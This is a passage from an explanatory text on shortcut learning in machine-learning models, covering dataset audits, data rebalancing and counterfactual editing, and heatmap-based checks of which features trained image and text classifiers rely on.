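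These figures come from a 2025 preprint. *npj Digital Medicine* has since published the study, according to ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's article on the study, *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, also lists image height, image width and year as the highest-risk attributes.

Pavlak and colleagues had found a similar problem in HAM10000, a skin-lesion dataset from two sites. Among the attributes they ranked, the source of the photograph came first, ahead of skin colour, rulers and ink markings. ICT Health describes how such links can arise. One clinic mainly treated patients at high risk of skin cancer, and another was a general practice. They used different cameras, and one regularly included rulers in its photographs to track the growth of lesions. A model could learn to associate the camera and the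 ruler with cancer, and then fail on photographs that patients take with their phones. Lower-ranked attributes can matter too. The Jerusalem Post mentions a model that produced 40% more false positives when clinicians' markings were visible.

People usually can't see which camera took a picture, though they can see a ruler in it. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) investigated why image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other models to use, can detect such differences. The researchers recompressed the pictures in ImageNet, a standard dataset of labelled photographs, with 22 combinations of JPEG settings. They assigned a combination to each class of object and varied the share of pictures that received it instead of a random one.

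When the compression settings were unrelated to the classes, a simple classifier could hardly predict the settings from the trained network's output. As the link between settings and classes became stronger, the settings became easier to predict, and so did properties that the researchers had not manipulated, including the make of the camera. Accuracy fell on ordinary test pictures but rose on those compressed by the same rule as the training set.

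The natural links in ImageNet are much weaker. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between JPEG settings and class is 0.047 in the standard version and 0.067 in a larger one. Even so, networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to camera and processing traces, although their training also differed in minor ways. In a second experiment, Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on three sets of 6.4 million captioned web photographs, selected to have weaker or stronger links between topic and camera settings. Football pictures, for example, tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Stronger links again made camera differences interfere more with recognition.

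Auditors of image data should save the camera model, compression settings and original dimensions before anyone processes the files. Switching to generated images may not stop networks from picking up traces of processing. Stojnić and colleagues found that networks trained on images from Stable Diffusion were about as sensitive to these traces as networks trained on real photographs.

### Medical notes and sentence pairs

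For text, Drenkow and colleagues audited 5,201 excerpts from medical records, each containing a word that might indicate a doctor's bias and the ten words on either side of it. The task is to decide whether the language stigmatises the patient. The word "claims", for example, can cast doubt on what a patient said, or it can refer to insurance. The audit covered three sets of words, relating to patients' credibility, their compliance with medical advice, and their appearance or demeanour. The attributes audited were race, sex and clinical specialty.

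Specialty had a higher utility than race or sex for compliance and appearance. This is consistent with earlier work on the same data, in which models probably did not encode race or sex beyond what specialty could explain. But all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients in the dataset were women, and about 95% of the paediatrics patients were Black, so a model that relied on specialty could still treat these patients differently.

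When an input has several parts, auditors can also run a partial-input test, which needs no attributes. They train a model on one part alone and compare its accuracy with chance. In a well-known example, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The answer depends on how the sentences relate, so a model that sees only the second should not beat chance.

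In 2018 Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues reported in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that a simple classifier given only the second sentence of each pair chose the right answer for about 67% of the pairs in one large dataset, SNLI, and 53% in another, MultiNLI. Guessing would get about a third right. The classifier succeeded because of how the examples were written. Crowd workers received a first sentence and wrote a second to fit each label, and for contradictions they often used words such as "nobody" or "never". These traces, called annotation artefacts, explain why words like "never" were a shortcut in the sentence task that Sagawa and colleagues used.

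A dataset can pass this test and still contain a shortcut that involves both sentences, such as word overlap. "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not imply it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a test set called HANS from pairs with this kind of overlap. The first sentence implies the second in only half of the pairs. Models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, a leading language model of the time, usually answered that it did, so they did very badly on the other half. Unlike a partial-input test, HANS requires a model trained on the full task, and its designers had to suspect the word-overlap shortcut before building it.

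Partial-input tests can work for images too. Pavlak and colleagues cite studies in which researchers removed potentially relevant parts of skin-lesion pictures and measured how well models could still classify them. If accuracy stays well above chance, something other than the lesion probably predicts the label.

### Intensive-care records

In tabular data, the attributes an auditor checks are often the model's own inputs. Drenkow and colleagues audited 34,386 intensive-care records with 40 features that a model would use to predict whether the patient died. The features included vital signs, drugs, ethnicity, insurance and whether particular measurements were missing.

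Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values. A missing temperature was easy to detect because the table marked it with a negative placeholder. Missing values can be shortcuts because hospitals have different rules for ordering tests, so which results are missing can depend on the hospital as well as the patient's condition. Use of a ventilator or norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, was also highly detectable. These attributes are harder to judge because they indicate severe illness but also depend on doctors' treatment decisions, as asthma patients' survival did in the pneumonia data.

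Drenkow and colleagues compared detectability with how easily they could recover each attribute from the internal representation of a trained mortality model. The rank correlation was between 0.75 and 0.92, depending on which of six model types they used to measure detectability. They suggest combining a few models of different complexity, since a single one may give an incomplete picture. The agreement supports using detectability to measure what a model can learn, but it doesn't establish that the mortality model used those attributes in its predictions.

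### Estimating the worst case

Utility and detectability don't directly predict errors, and Drenkow and colleagues caution against comparing their values across datasets. G-AUDIT therefore has an optional step that estimates how much a shortcut could reduce performance. Auditors add an artificial attribute that is easy to detect, such as a watermark, an extra word or an extra column. The attribute matches the label exactly at first, and auditors then flip it in some examples to reduce its utility.

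At each level of utility, they train a model and test it on two datasets. In one, the artificial attribute has the same relationship to the label as in training. In the other, it always indicates the wrong label. The difference in AUC, the ranking measure used for the pneumonia models, between the two tests estimates the worst-case loss for a real attribute with the same utility.

The estimated loss in AUC was about 0.2 for the top attributes in the skin-lesion data and up to 0.2 for some attributes in the intensive-care data. A model with an AUC of 0.90 in an ordinary test could fall to 0.70. The actual loss would usually be smaller, because real attributes can be harder to detect and their links with the label rarely reverse in every case. But the estimate covers one attribute at a time, and several links could fail together when a model moves to a new hospital.

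The evidence that these measures predict harm comes mainly from artefacts that researchers planted. Pavlak and colleagues varied the artefact and how strongly it was linked to the diagnosis, and their audit detected the artefact in 32 of 36 combinations. The four it missed all involved very light JPEG compression, which reduced the models' AUC by only 0.0003 on average. Among artefacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to cause larger losses. The measures may predict harm less reliably for real attributes, since the camera, the clinic and the year often change together.

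### What dataset documentation adds

Auditors who did not collect the data depend on its documentation for the attributes and for an explanation of the links they find. A common format is the datasheet, a structured description of how a dataset was made and what it was intended for. *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers often discover shortcuts after a dataset's release, and that these discoveries may never be added to the original documentation. CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, was released without a datasheet. Some of its creators later helped write one, but the dataset's own page doesn't link to it.

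Auditors should therefore search for later work on a dataset as well as reading its official description. To make this easier, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues propose a continuously updated review. Their demonstration version links 16 medical-image datasets to 24 later contributions, including evidence of shortcuts and additional annotations. It does not yet have a way to check the quality of contributions.

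Recording where each example came from is particularly important when a team combines datasets, because an example's source may then predict its label. Public datasets often have similar problems before anyone combines them. *State of abdominal CT datasets* assessed public collections of abdominal scans with at least 100 cases and found nine with a high risk of three or more types of bias.

More detailed records would make audits more useful, but they can also make patients easier to identify, so a hospital may have good reason to withhold the attributes an auditor needs.

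### Unrecorded shortcuts and false alarms

G-AUDIT can't flag an attribute that nobody recorded. ICT Health mentions a model that was supposed to predict people's gender from photographs of their eyes but relied mainly on mascara. An audit could have caught this only if the dataset had a column for mascara. Nobody had recorded the copyright tag in the horse pictures either. Auditors can look through examples from each class and add columns for what they notice, but they won't notice most camera traces.

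Checking attributes individually can also miss combinations. Suppose a lesion is malignant when exactly one of two settings is on and benign otherwise, and all four combinations of settings are equally common. Each setting then has a utility of zero, although together they determine the label.

An attribute can rank highly and still be one the model should use. The shape of a lesion's border, for example, could score highly on both measures. The scores alone can't distinguish it from a camera trace, so a domain expert reviews the attributes at the end of the audit. A model trained on the data may not rely on an attribute the expert rejects. The team can either change the data to break the link between the attribute and the label, or train a model and check whether it uses the attribute.

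## Changing the training data to break a shortcut

When an audit finds an attribute that predicts the label but has no role in the task, the team can change the data so that the attribute stops being useful. The easiest option is to use the existing examples in different proportions. If too few examples go against the shortcut, the team may have to collect more of them. A team without group labels can look for these examples among a model's errors, or pay people to label a small part of the data. Rewriting or editing individual examples takes the most work.

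### Balancing the groups

Balancing gives every group the same influence on training. Subsampling does this by discarding examples from the larger groups until each is as small as the smallest. Resampling keeps every example but draws those in smaller groups more often. In the earlier example of 1,000 bird pictures, the background matched the label 98% of the time. Subsampling would keep ten pictures from each group and discard the other 960, while resampling would draw each rare picture 49 times as often as each common one. Either way, the background would match the label in half of the pictures used for training, so it would no longer help predict the label.

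These simple methods are hard to beat. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compares them with standard training and with group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that changes the training objective to give more weight to groups with high error. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Celebrity faces | Waterbirds | Sentence pairs | Online comments | Average |
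| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Resampling to equal classes | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Resampling to equal groups | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Subsampling to equal groups | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Subsampling had the best score on Waterbirds, although it used only 224 of the 4,795 training images (four times the 56 in the smallest group). It was also faster, taking 5 minutes per pass through the data compared with 39 for group DRO.

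The sentence pairs are the main exception. Their shortcut, a negation word, appears in only about 7% of the pairs, so a model has to learn other features too. Subsampling to equal groups discards about 96% of the pairs to remove this fairly minor shortcut. Group DRO, which keeps all the pairs, scored about nine points higher.

Balancing the classes needs no group labels, and it helped somewhat because the rare groups in these datasets tend to belong to the rarer class. But subsampling to equal classes averaged 69.6%, which was worse than standard training. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that subsampling sometimes discards the few examples that go against the shortcut.

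Group labels mattered most for choosing between trained models. All the scores in the table come from models that the researchers selected by worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they selected by average accuracy instead, the mean score fell by 10.4 points for subsampling and 15.6 for standard training. The selection method probably explains much of the difference between the 85.5% for standard training on Waterbirds here and the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported. Because baselines vary so much, a method's gain is only meaningful when measured against standard training in the same study.

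Resampling also doesn't stop a network from memorising the rare examples. For linear models that can separate the classes perfectly, the final solution depends only on the examples closest to the boundary, and drawing some examples more often doesn't change it. Developers therefore have to stop training early or otherwise limit how closely the model fits the data. When Idrissi and colleagues relaxed these limits, resampling to equal groups lost 12 points on average and subsampling lost 1.5. They recommend trying subsampling first.

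Balancing also becomes impractical when there are several shortcuts, because the number of groups doubles with each one. One experiment in Alavi's *Peel, Don't Whack* used 8,000 pictures of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts, each of which matched the label 95% of the time. All four disagree with the label in about 6 of every million pictures, so the training set probably contained no such picture. Three methods that use group labels, including group DRO, reached at most 43.6% accuracy in the worst group.

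### Collecting the missing cases

If a group is too small to balance, the team can collect more examples of it, but collecting data the same way as before is inefficient. In the bird example, each rare group makes up 1% of the pictures, so finding 480 more waterbirds on land would take about 48,000 new pictures. A photographer looking specifically for waterbirds on land would need only 480. Idrissi and colleagues question the advice to "just collect more data" when the goal is worst-group accuracy, since subsampling did so well with so little data.

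For skin photographs from a cancer clinic and a general practice, the missing cases would be benign lesions from the cancer clinic and malignant ones from the general practice. The team has to know the shortcut in advance. It should also collect the new cases in the same way as the old ones. If all the new waterbirds on land came from one park, for example, features of that park could become a shortcut.

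Sometimes nobody can collect the missing cases. Celebrity photographs contain few blond men (1,387 of 162,770 training pictures in the standard dataset), and a balanced collection might need other sources that introduce their own shortcuts. The pneumonia records lacked asthma patients who had received the same care as other patients, and no hospital could ethically withhold intensive care to obtain such cases.

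### Filtering out easy examples

A team without group labels might try to use difficulty to find the useful examples. Waterbirds on land are hard for a model that relies on the background, so discarding the easy examples should leave a more balanced set. Researchers developed difficulty scores to save computing time by training on a small, informative subset. A common score measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the correct answer.

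Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested such scores on ten datasets with known shortcuts. Keeping the hardest 40% of examples by this score gave higher worst-group accuracy than keeping a random 40% on six datasets, equal accuracy on one and lower accuracy on three. It raised worst-group accuracy from 58.2% to 74.6% on Waterbirds, but the same rule lowered it from 58.9% to 38.3% on celebrity faces, where keeping the easiest 40% gave 79.0%.

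Keeping only the hardest examples also tends to fail when the subset is very small. On Waterbirds, the subset had to exceed about 10% of the data to beat a random selection, and on some other datasets about 40%. The hardest examples include mislabelled and very unusual ones, from which a model learns little. To check this, Dharmasiri and colleagues built subsets with identical group sizes. Choosing the hardest examples within each group gave worse results than choosing at random, so equal groups alone don't guarantee a robust model. Leaving out the hardest 3% of examples helped in several cases where small subsets had failed. Dharmasiri and colleagues advise checking that any filtered set does at least as well as a random one of the same size.

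More fundamentally, a single difficulty score mixes the shortcut with the core feature. Fazla and Hashemi (2026) show in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* that removing the background from a Waterbirds picture changes its score considerably. So an ordinary bird on an unusual background can look more informative than an unusual bird on an ordinary background. Measures of similarity between pictures, which some selection methods also use, likewise matched pictures with similar backgrounds even when the birds were very different.

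Fazla and Hashemi explain this with a simplified model of training in which the shortcut agrees with the label in a fraction α of the examples. The shortcut dominates early training if its strength multiplied by (2α − 1) exceeds the core feature's strength. When α is 95%, this happens once the shortcut is more than about 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. The expected error is then lower than a coin flip's for examples that follow the shortcut and higher for those that don't, however clear the bird is. Any score based on this error therefore mainly separates examples by background.

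To fix this, they train two models. The first gives extra weight to the examples it already fits best, which pushes it towards the shortcut. The second learns what the first leaves unexplained, which should be mostly the core feature. Each example then has one difficulty score for the shortcut and another for the core feature. The method first selects examples that are hard for the shortcut model, then fills the remaining places using the core-feature score. The table shows worst-group accuracy after training on 10% of the data. The shortcut is the background in the first three datasets and colour in the last.

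| Selection | Waterbirds | MetaShift | UrbanCars | Coloured digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 62.2% | 66.0% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Easiest examples | 39.9% | 53.5% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Hardest examples | 88.1% | 35.2% | 28.5% | 52.7% |
| Two-model method | 91.9% | 79.4% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Equal groups (uses group labels) | 92.7% | 70.1% | 84.0% | 71.7% |

The two-model method matched or beat group balancing on three of the four datasets without using group labels. However, its average accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.8%, compared with 98.0% for a model trained on all the data with equal class weights. Like other methods that work without group labels, it relies on the first model learning the shortcut. If the core feature is easier to learn than the shortcut, the method could select the wrong examples.

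### Asking people about a few images

A small amount of human labelling can replace that assumption. Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *SLIM*, ask people whether a model is looking at the right part of an image, and they need answers for only a few images. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary model and compute a heatmap for each image.
2. Group images that have similar content in the highlighted areas, and pick the most typical image from each group.
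3. Ask people whether the heatmap for each of these images highlights the right thing, and use their answers to estimate the answer for similar images.
4. Discard the images where the model probably looked at the wrong thing. In the rest, treat the highlighted part as the core feature and everything else as its surroundings.
5. Select a subset in which each kind of core feature appears in varied surroundings, and train a new model on it in the ordinary way.

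People checked fewer than 3% of the training images in each dataset, and worst-group accuracy rose considerably.

| Dataset | Images checked | Standard training | SLIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 120 (2.5%) | 62.6% | 89.1% |
| Celebrity faces | 200 (0.12%) | 47.7% | 89.4% |
| Skin lesions | 120 (0.7%) | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| Objects in varied settings (NICO) | 40 (1.8%) | 11.9% | 78.0% |
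| Nine broad ImageNet classes | 180 (0.4%) | 55.3% | 68.1% |

Average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 91.7% on Waterbirds but rose from 79.0% to 88.5% on the skin lesions. The new models trained on only 10% to 20% of the original images. Checking 60 images instead of 120 lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 78.2%, while checking more than 120 made little difference.

The question about heatmaps was also easier to answer than a question about the shortcut itself. Xuan and colleagues recruited 60 people for each task. On Waterbirds, a judgement took about 4.5 seconds, so one person could check 120 images in nine minutes. On average, 94.6% of answers about a heatmap agreed with the most common answer for that image, compared with 81.9% when people labelled the background. On NICO, which has more varied backgrounds, the figures were 95.1% and 70.1%.

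This approach can only find shortcuts that appear in a different part of the image from the object. A heatmap cannot pinpoint a camera trace that covers the whole image, and a heatmap centred on a skin lesion would look correct even if the model were using that trace.

If people can recognise the shortcut, they can instead label it in a few examples and let a model estimate the labels for the rest. *SpurCon* (2026) does this with ten labelled examples per group. Its estimates had an AUC of 95.4% on Waterbirds and 97.3% on chest X-rays, but only 80.9% on skin lesions. A team could use such estimates to balance the groups, though wrong estimates would leave part of the shortcut in place.

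### Rewriting examples by hand

People can also create the missing cases by editing existing ones. A counterfactual example is a copy of an example with only one feature changed. If the writer changes the core feature, the label changes too, but the shortcut feature stays the same.

Suppose that 80 of 100 reviews of horror films are negative, so a model could learn to treat horror as a sign of a bad review. Someone who doesn't know about this shortcut can still remove it by adding a rewrite of each review that expresses the opposite opinion but keeps the genre. The rewrites add 80 positive and 20 negative reviews, so there are now 100 of each and the genre no longer predicts the opinion.

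Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the opinion in about 2,500 film reviews while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. One worker changed a "worst ever" scene to a "wildest ever" one and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Others added sarcasm or qualifying words. Workers also edited sentence pairs so that, for example, a second sentence that had followed from the first now contradicted it. Rewriting took about five minutes for a review and four for a sentence. Payments to workers totalled $10,778 for the whole study.

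A network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of original test reviews correctly but only 55.7% of rewritten ones. One trained on the rewritten reviews scored 89.1% on rewritten reviews and 62.5% on originals. One trained on both scored 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on rewrites. BERT, a more capable language model, was less sensitive to rewritten reviews, but its accuracy fell by more than 30 points on sentence pairs with a rewritten first sentence.

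Kaushik and colleagues also ran a partial-input test on the sentence pairs. A network given only the second sentence was right for 69% of the original pairs. When they trained it on second sentences from the combined data, it did little better than guessing.

These results don't establish that rewriting is worth the money, because adding rewrites also makes the training set larger. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) compared rewritten sentence pairs with a similar amount of ordinary data. Both improved accuracy on data from other sources, but the rewrites did no better than the ordinary data and could make models less reliable on tests designed to expose shortcuts. The paper still recommends counterfactual examples for testing, where experts can target particular weaknesses.

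Joshi and He (2021) explain in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* how rewriting examples can do harm. In their example, a sentence about a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, implies a second sentence, that the two children are eating something. A worker changes "eating" to "drinking" in the second sentence, which now contradicts the first. Every other word stays the same, so a simple model trained on this pair learns to use only the verb. It will miss the contradiction when someone changes "two children" to "three children" instead. The number is a core feature, but because nobody edited it, the training data does not distinguish it from a shortcut.

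Joshi and He also prove that, for a linear model, editing every core feature completely removes the model's reliance on the shortcut. They show that if the edits cover features that carry less than about 77% of the core signal, the model can have a larger error than one trained without any edits. The exact figure depends on their assumptions, but it shows how complete the edits may need to be.

They found a similar effect in real sentence pairs. All the models in this comparison trained on 1,400 examples. A model trained on edits that inserted words scored 79.3% on new examples of the same kind, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on ordinary pairs. But it scored lower than the ordinary model on other kinds of edit, with 67.8% against 75.2% on replaced words and 55.0% against 69.3% on changes to negation. Training on more kinds of edit, with the total number of examples fixed, improved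 accuracy on text from other sources.

Crowd workers tend to rely on a few easy kinds of edit, which can create new shortcuts. Joshi and He found that the rewritten sentence pairs strengthened two known shortcuts, word overlap and negation. A team that pays for rewrites should therefore ask for varied edits and audit the finished dataset again.

Another approach is to edit the shortcut and keep the label, for example by moving a waterbird from water to land. The editor has to know the shortcut but doesn't need to find every core feature. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) automate part of this in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* by hiding image regions that a model relies on heavily, so it has to learn from the rest. This improved results on several general robustness tests. But the hidden region may be a core feature, such as a swan's neck, so the method spreads the model's reliance over more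 features without removing a particular shortcut.

### When fixing one shortcut strengthens another

Real data usually contain several shortcuts, and a team may know about only some of them. Li, Evtimov and colleagues reported in 2023 that reducing reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on another, which they called the Whac-a-Mole dilemma. Without the hair-colour column, Khani and Liang's lipstick model similarly became more sensitive to earrings.

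Alavi measured the effect on UrbanCars, a set of car pictures in which a model can use either the background or a second object as a shortcut. One method trains a model, then trains a second one with extra copies of the examples the first got wrong. This closed the accuracy gap due to the background but widened the gap due to the second object to 16.4 points.

Alavi's theory describes when this happens in a simplified linear model. The core feature and each shortcut have a strength. In one version of the theory, a feature's strength is the natural logarithm of the odds that it agrees with the label. Strengths of 2, 3 and 4 then correspond to agreement in about 88%, 95% and 98% of the training examples. Training on edited examples in which a shortcut varies at random neutralises it, so its strength no longer counts. For any group,

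margin = core strength + shortcuts that agree with the label − shortcuts that disagree,

where the sum includes only shortcuts that are still active. The model classifies the group correctly if the margin is above zero.

Suppose the bird has a strength of 3, the background 2 and a watermark 4.

| Group | Nothing neutralised | Background neutralised | Watermark neutralised | Both neutralised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
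| Both shortcuts agree with the label | 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 |
| Only the background disagrees | 3 − 2 + 4 = 5 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 |
| Only the watermark disagrees | 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 |
| Both disagree | 3 − 2 − 4 = −3 | 3 − 4 = −1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 |

At first, the model is wrong only when both shortcuts disagree with the label. Neutralising the background makes it also wrong when only the watermark disagrees, because the bird outweighs the watermark only when combined with the background. The worst margin still improves, from −3 to −1. In this model, neutralising another shortcut always improves the worst margin, even when it makes the model worse on some groups.

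Neutralising the watermark alone lets the model classify every group correctly, because the bird is a stronger feature than the background. In general, curators can stop neutralising shortcuts once the core feature outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined. Starting with the strongest shortcut reaches this point with the fewest edits.

To test this on photographs, Alavi built a version of Waterbirds with a semi-transparent watermark as a second shortcut. The background matched the label 95% of the time and the watermark 90%. Worst-group accuracy was 66.5% with standard training, 93.4% after neutralising the background, 85.8% after neutralising the watermark and 98.2% after neutralising both. There was also a small side effect. Neutralising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark did not match the label, and neutralising the watermark lowered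 it from 91.9% to 86.2% where only the background did not match.

Networks trained on the cat and dog pictures with four shortcuts also largely followed the theory. Neutralising all four shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone. Of the significant changes in group accuracy, 97.6% went in the predicted direction. However, groups in which every misleading shortcut had already been neutralised lost 8.5 points on average, although the theory predicted no change. The animal was hard to recognise in these pictures, and the remaining shortcuts had been helping the networks classify it.

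The side effect can be large when many shortcuts remain. Alavi added four more shortcuts to the cat and dog pictures and neutralised only the original four. Accuracy then fell by 42.4 points on groups where only the new shortcuts were misleading. A team that fixes every shortcut on its list should test for others.

### Choosing edits and catching bad ones

Alavi's procedure, called PEEL, looks for active shortcuts in rounds. It applies each candidate edit to many images and measures how much the model's score changes, compared with harmless edits such as flipping the picture. A person or a separate check then examines a sample of the edits that have more effect than the harmless ones, and the model is retrained on the edits that pass. The rounds continue until no candidate has more effect than the harmless edits.

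Measuring the score is more reliable than counting changed predictions, because when eight shortcuts all favour the same prediction, changing one rarely changes it. In Alavi's experiment, counting changed predictions detected no shortcut in three of five runs, while measuring the score detected all eight.

The check matters because some edits damage the core feature. If an editing program replaces a waterbird with a landbird but keeps the label "waterbird", training on the edited image teaches the model to ignore the bird. In the two-shortcut Waterbirds dataset, with only the background neutralised, a 5% share of such edits cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%.

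The additive rule explains why partial fixes are fragile. In the worked example, when only the watermark has been neutralised, the bird has a strength of 3 and the background 2. If about 8% of the edits swap the bird, the bird agrees with the label in 88% of the training examples instead of 95%. Its strength falls to 2 and no longer exceeds the background's. When both shortcuts are neutralised, no shortcut competes with the bird, and in theory the model can tolerate bad edits up to a rate of 50%.

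Alavi's first estimates for the Waterbirds experiment were too optimistic, at 10% with the background neutralised and 50% with both shortcuts neutralised. After the results came in, Alavi corrected them for the unequal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds. The corrected estimates, 3% and 21%, matched the experiment better. A small sample can't confirm a rate as low as 3%. If a reviewer checks 50 random edits and finds nothing wrong, the true rate of bad edits could still be almost 6% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 3% takes about 100 checks with no bad edits.

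PEEL found both shortcuts and scored 98.2% on the two-shortcut version of Waterbirds when it used exact edits and a check. Without the check it scored 85.6%, and methods that use group labels scored at most 89.6%. The edits were exact because Alavi had assembled the pictures from separate birds, backgrounds and watermarks. Most teams would have to generate edits with an image model.

Alavi tested this with a version of PEEL that identifies possible shortcuts by comparing images the model gets wrong with images it confidently gets right. PEEL then made the edits either exactly, with tools built for each dataset, or with an image generator.

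| Worst-group accuracy | Standard training | Exact edits | Generated edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-shortcut Waterbirds | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% |
| Celebrity faces | 44.8% | not available | 42.8% |

Generated edits did much worse than exact ones on all three datasets that allow the comparison, and they didn't help on celebrity faces. They rarely damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background. In these experiments, the procedure usually identified the right shortcut, but the image generator failed to remove it.

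Machine-written edits have worked better for text. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to rewrite film reviews more freely than the crowd workers had. Training on these rewrites improved accuracy on both familiar and new kinds of text, and in some settings the rewrites were more useful than the handwritten edits. The larger edits also made the language more varied, which may reduce the problem Joshi and He found with repetitive edits.

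For sentence pairs, developers may not need to find the shortcut first. Alavi trained a model on data rewritten automatically in 12 ways that keep the label, and accuracy on HANS, the word-overlap test, rose from 59.0% to 64.7%. Using all 12 did at least as well as any method that tried to select the relevant ones.

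## Finding which features a trained model relies on

A model can still rely on a shortcut after a team has audited and changed its training data, because the team may have missed an attribute or removed only part of its link with the label. Checking this takes tests on the trained model:

1. List the features the model might rely on.
2. Change each feature, in the input or inside the model, keep everything else as constant as possible, and measure how the output changes.
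3. Ask a domain expert whether the features that affect the output belong to the task.

The second step is necessary because a model can contain information that it doesn't use. Suppose a network reduces each chest X-ray to two numbers, a for signs of pneumonia and b for the hospital's mark, and computes its score as 3a + 0b. Anyone who inspects the network can tell the hospital from b, but changing b doesn't affect the score. If the formula were 3a + 2b, the network would contain the same information and also use it.

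### Heatmaps

A heatmap scores each part of an input by its contribution to the model's decision. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the copyright tag in the horse pictures with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts from the model's output score and works backwards, dividing the relevance of each neuron among the neurons that feed it:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

Here z_ij is the amount that neuron i contributes to neuron j in the next layer. Suppose the score for "horse" is 4, and two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to it. If the pixels of the tag supply two thirds of the first neuron's input and none of the second's, the tag receives a relevance of 2 and the rest of the picture receives the other 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the heatmap splits the score among the pixels.

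Other methods define importance differently. Gradient methods measure how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly, and occlusion methods cover part of the picture and run the model again.

In one clear case, Delzer and Bender trained a network to recognise smiling celebrities after adding a watermark that was usually bolder on the smiling faces. The heatmaps showed that the network used the bold watermark as evidence for a smile, and in some pictures it did not use the mouth at all.

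Heatmaps are often ambiguous because they show only which part of an image influenced the model. If a heatmap highlights a bird, the model could be responding to the bird's shape or only to its colour. A few heatmaps that highlight the right object also don't show that a model is free of shortcuts, because those images may not contain the shortcut it uses.

### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

Someone who inspects heatmaps one at a time may need to look at a great many before finding a shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them into groups:

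1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of interest, and usually shrink it to reduce noise and computing time.
2. Measure how similar each pair of heatmaps is, for example with exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between them and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.
3. Link each heatmap to its most similar neighbours, which produces a network of linked pictures.
4. Use the structure of this network to describe each heatmap with a few numbers, and cluster those numbers.
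5. Have a person look at each cluster and decide what strategy it represents.

In Delzer and Bender's demonstration, half of the handwritten zeros were red and all other digits were white. SpRAy separated the zeros into two clusters according to whether the network recognised them by colour or by shape. The method can also use relevance scores from deeper layers of the network, which may separate features that overlap in the picture, such as a colour cast and a background texture.

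In one set of experiments, SpRAy worked poorly when features were complex or when very few examples went against the shortcut. This also makes its labels less reliable for repairing a model.

A team that already suspects an attribute can use it to interpret the heatmaps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares heatmaps from three models, but averages them over the whole dataset, which can hide a shortcut that affects only some pictures. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) adapts the method to single pictures.

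The method compares the audited model with a reference model trained for the same task on balanced data and an attribute model trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex. For each picture, it divides each model's heatmap into a grid and ranks the squares by relevance. It then measures how well the audited model's ranking agrees with the attribute model's after removing what the reference model's ranking explains. The squares that contribute to this agreement form a shortcut map. Swapping the roles of the reference and attribute models gives a task map. The method then groups pictures with similar pairs of maps.

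Achara and colleagues tested this on five datasets in which they planted strong links between an attribute and the label. In the chest X-ray dataset, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the shortcut was sex. The task maps highlighted the lungs, while the shortcut maps concentrated on the breast shadow or other areas outside the lungs. The groups also had very different error rates. The researchers estimated each group's error rate on half of the test images, then ranked the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% contained 31% to 74% of all errors, depending on the dataset and network type, so an auditor could start with those images.

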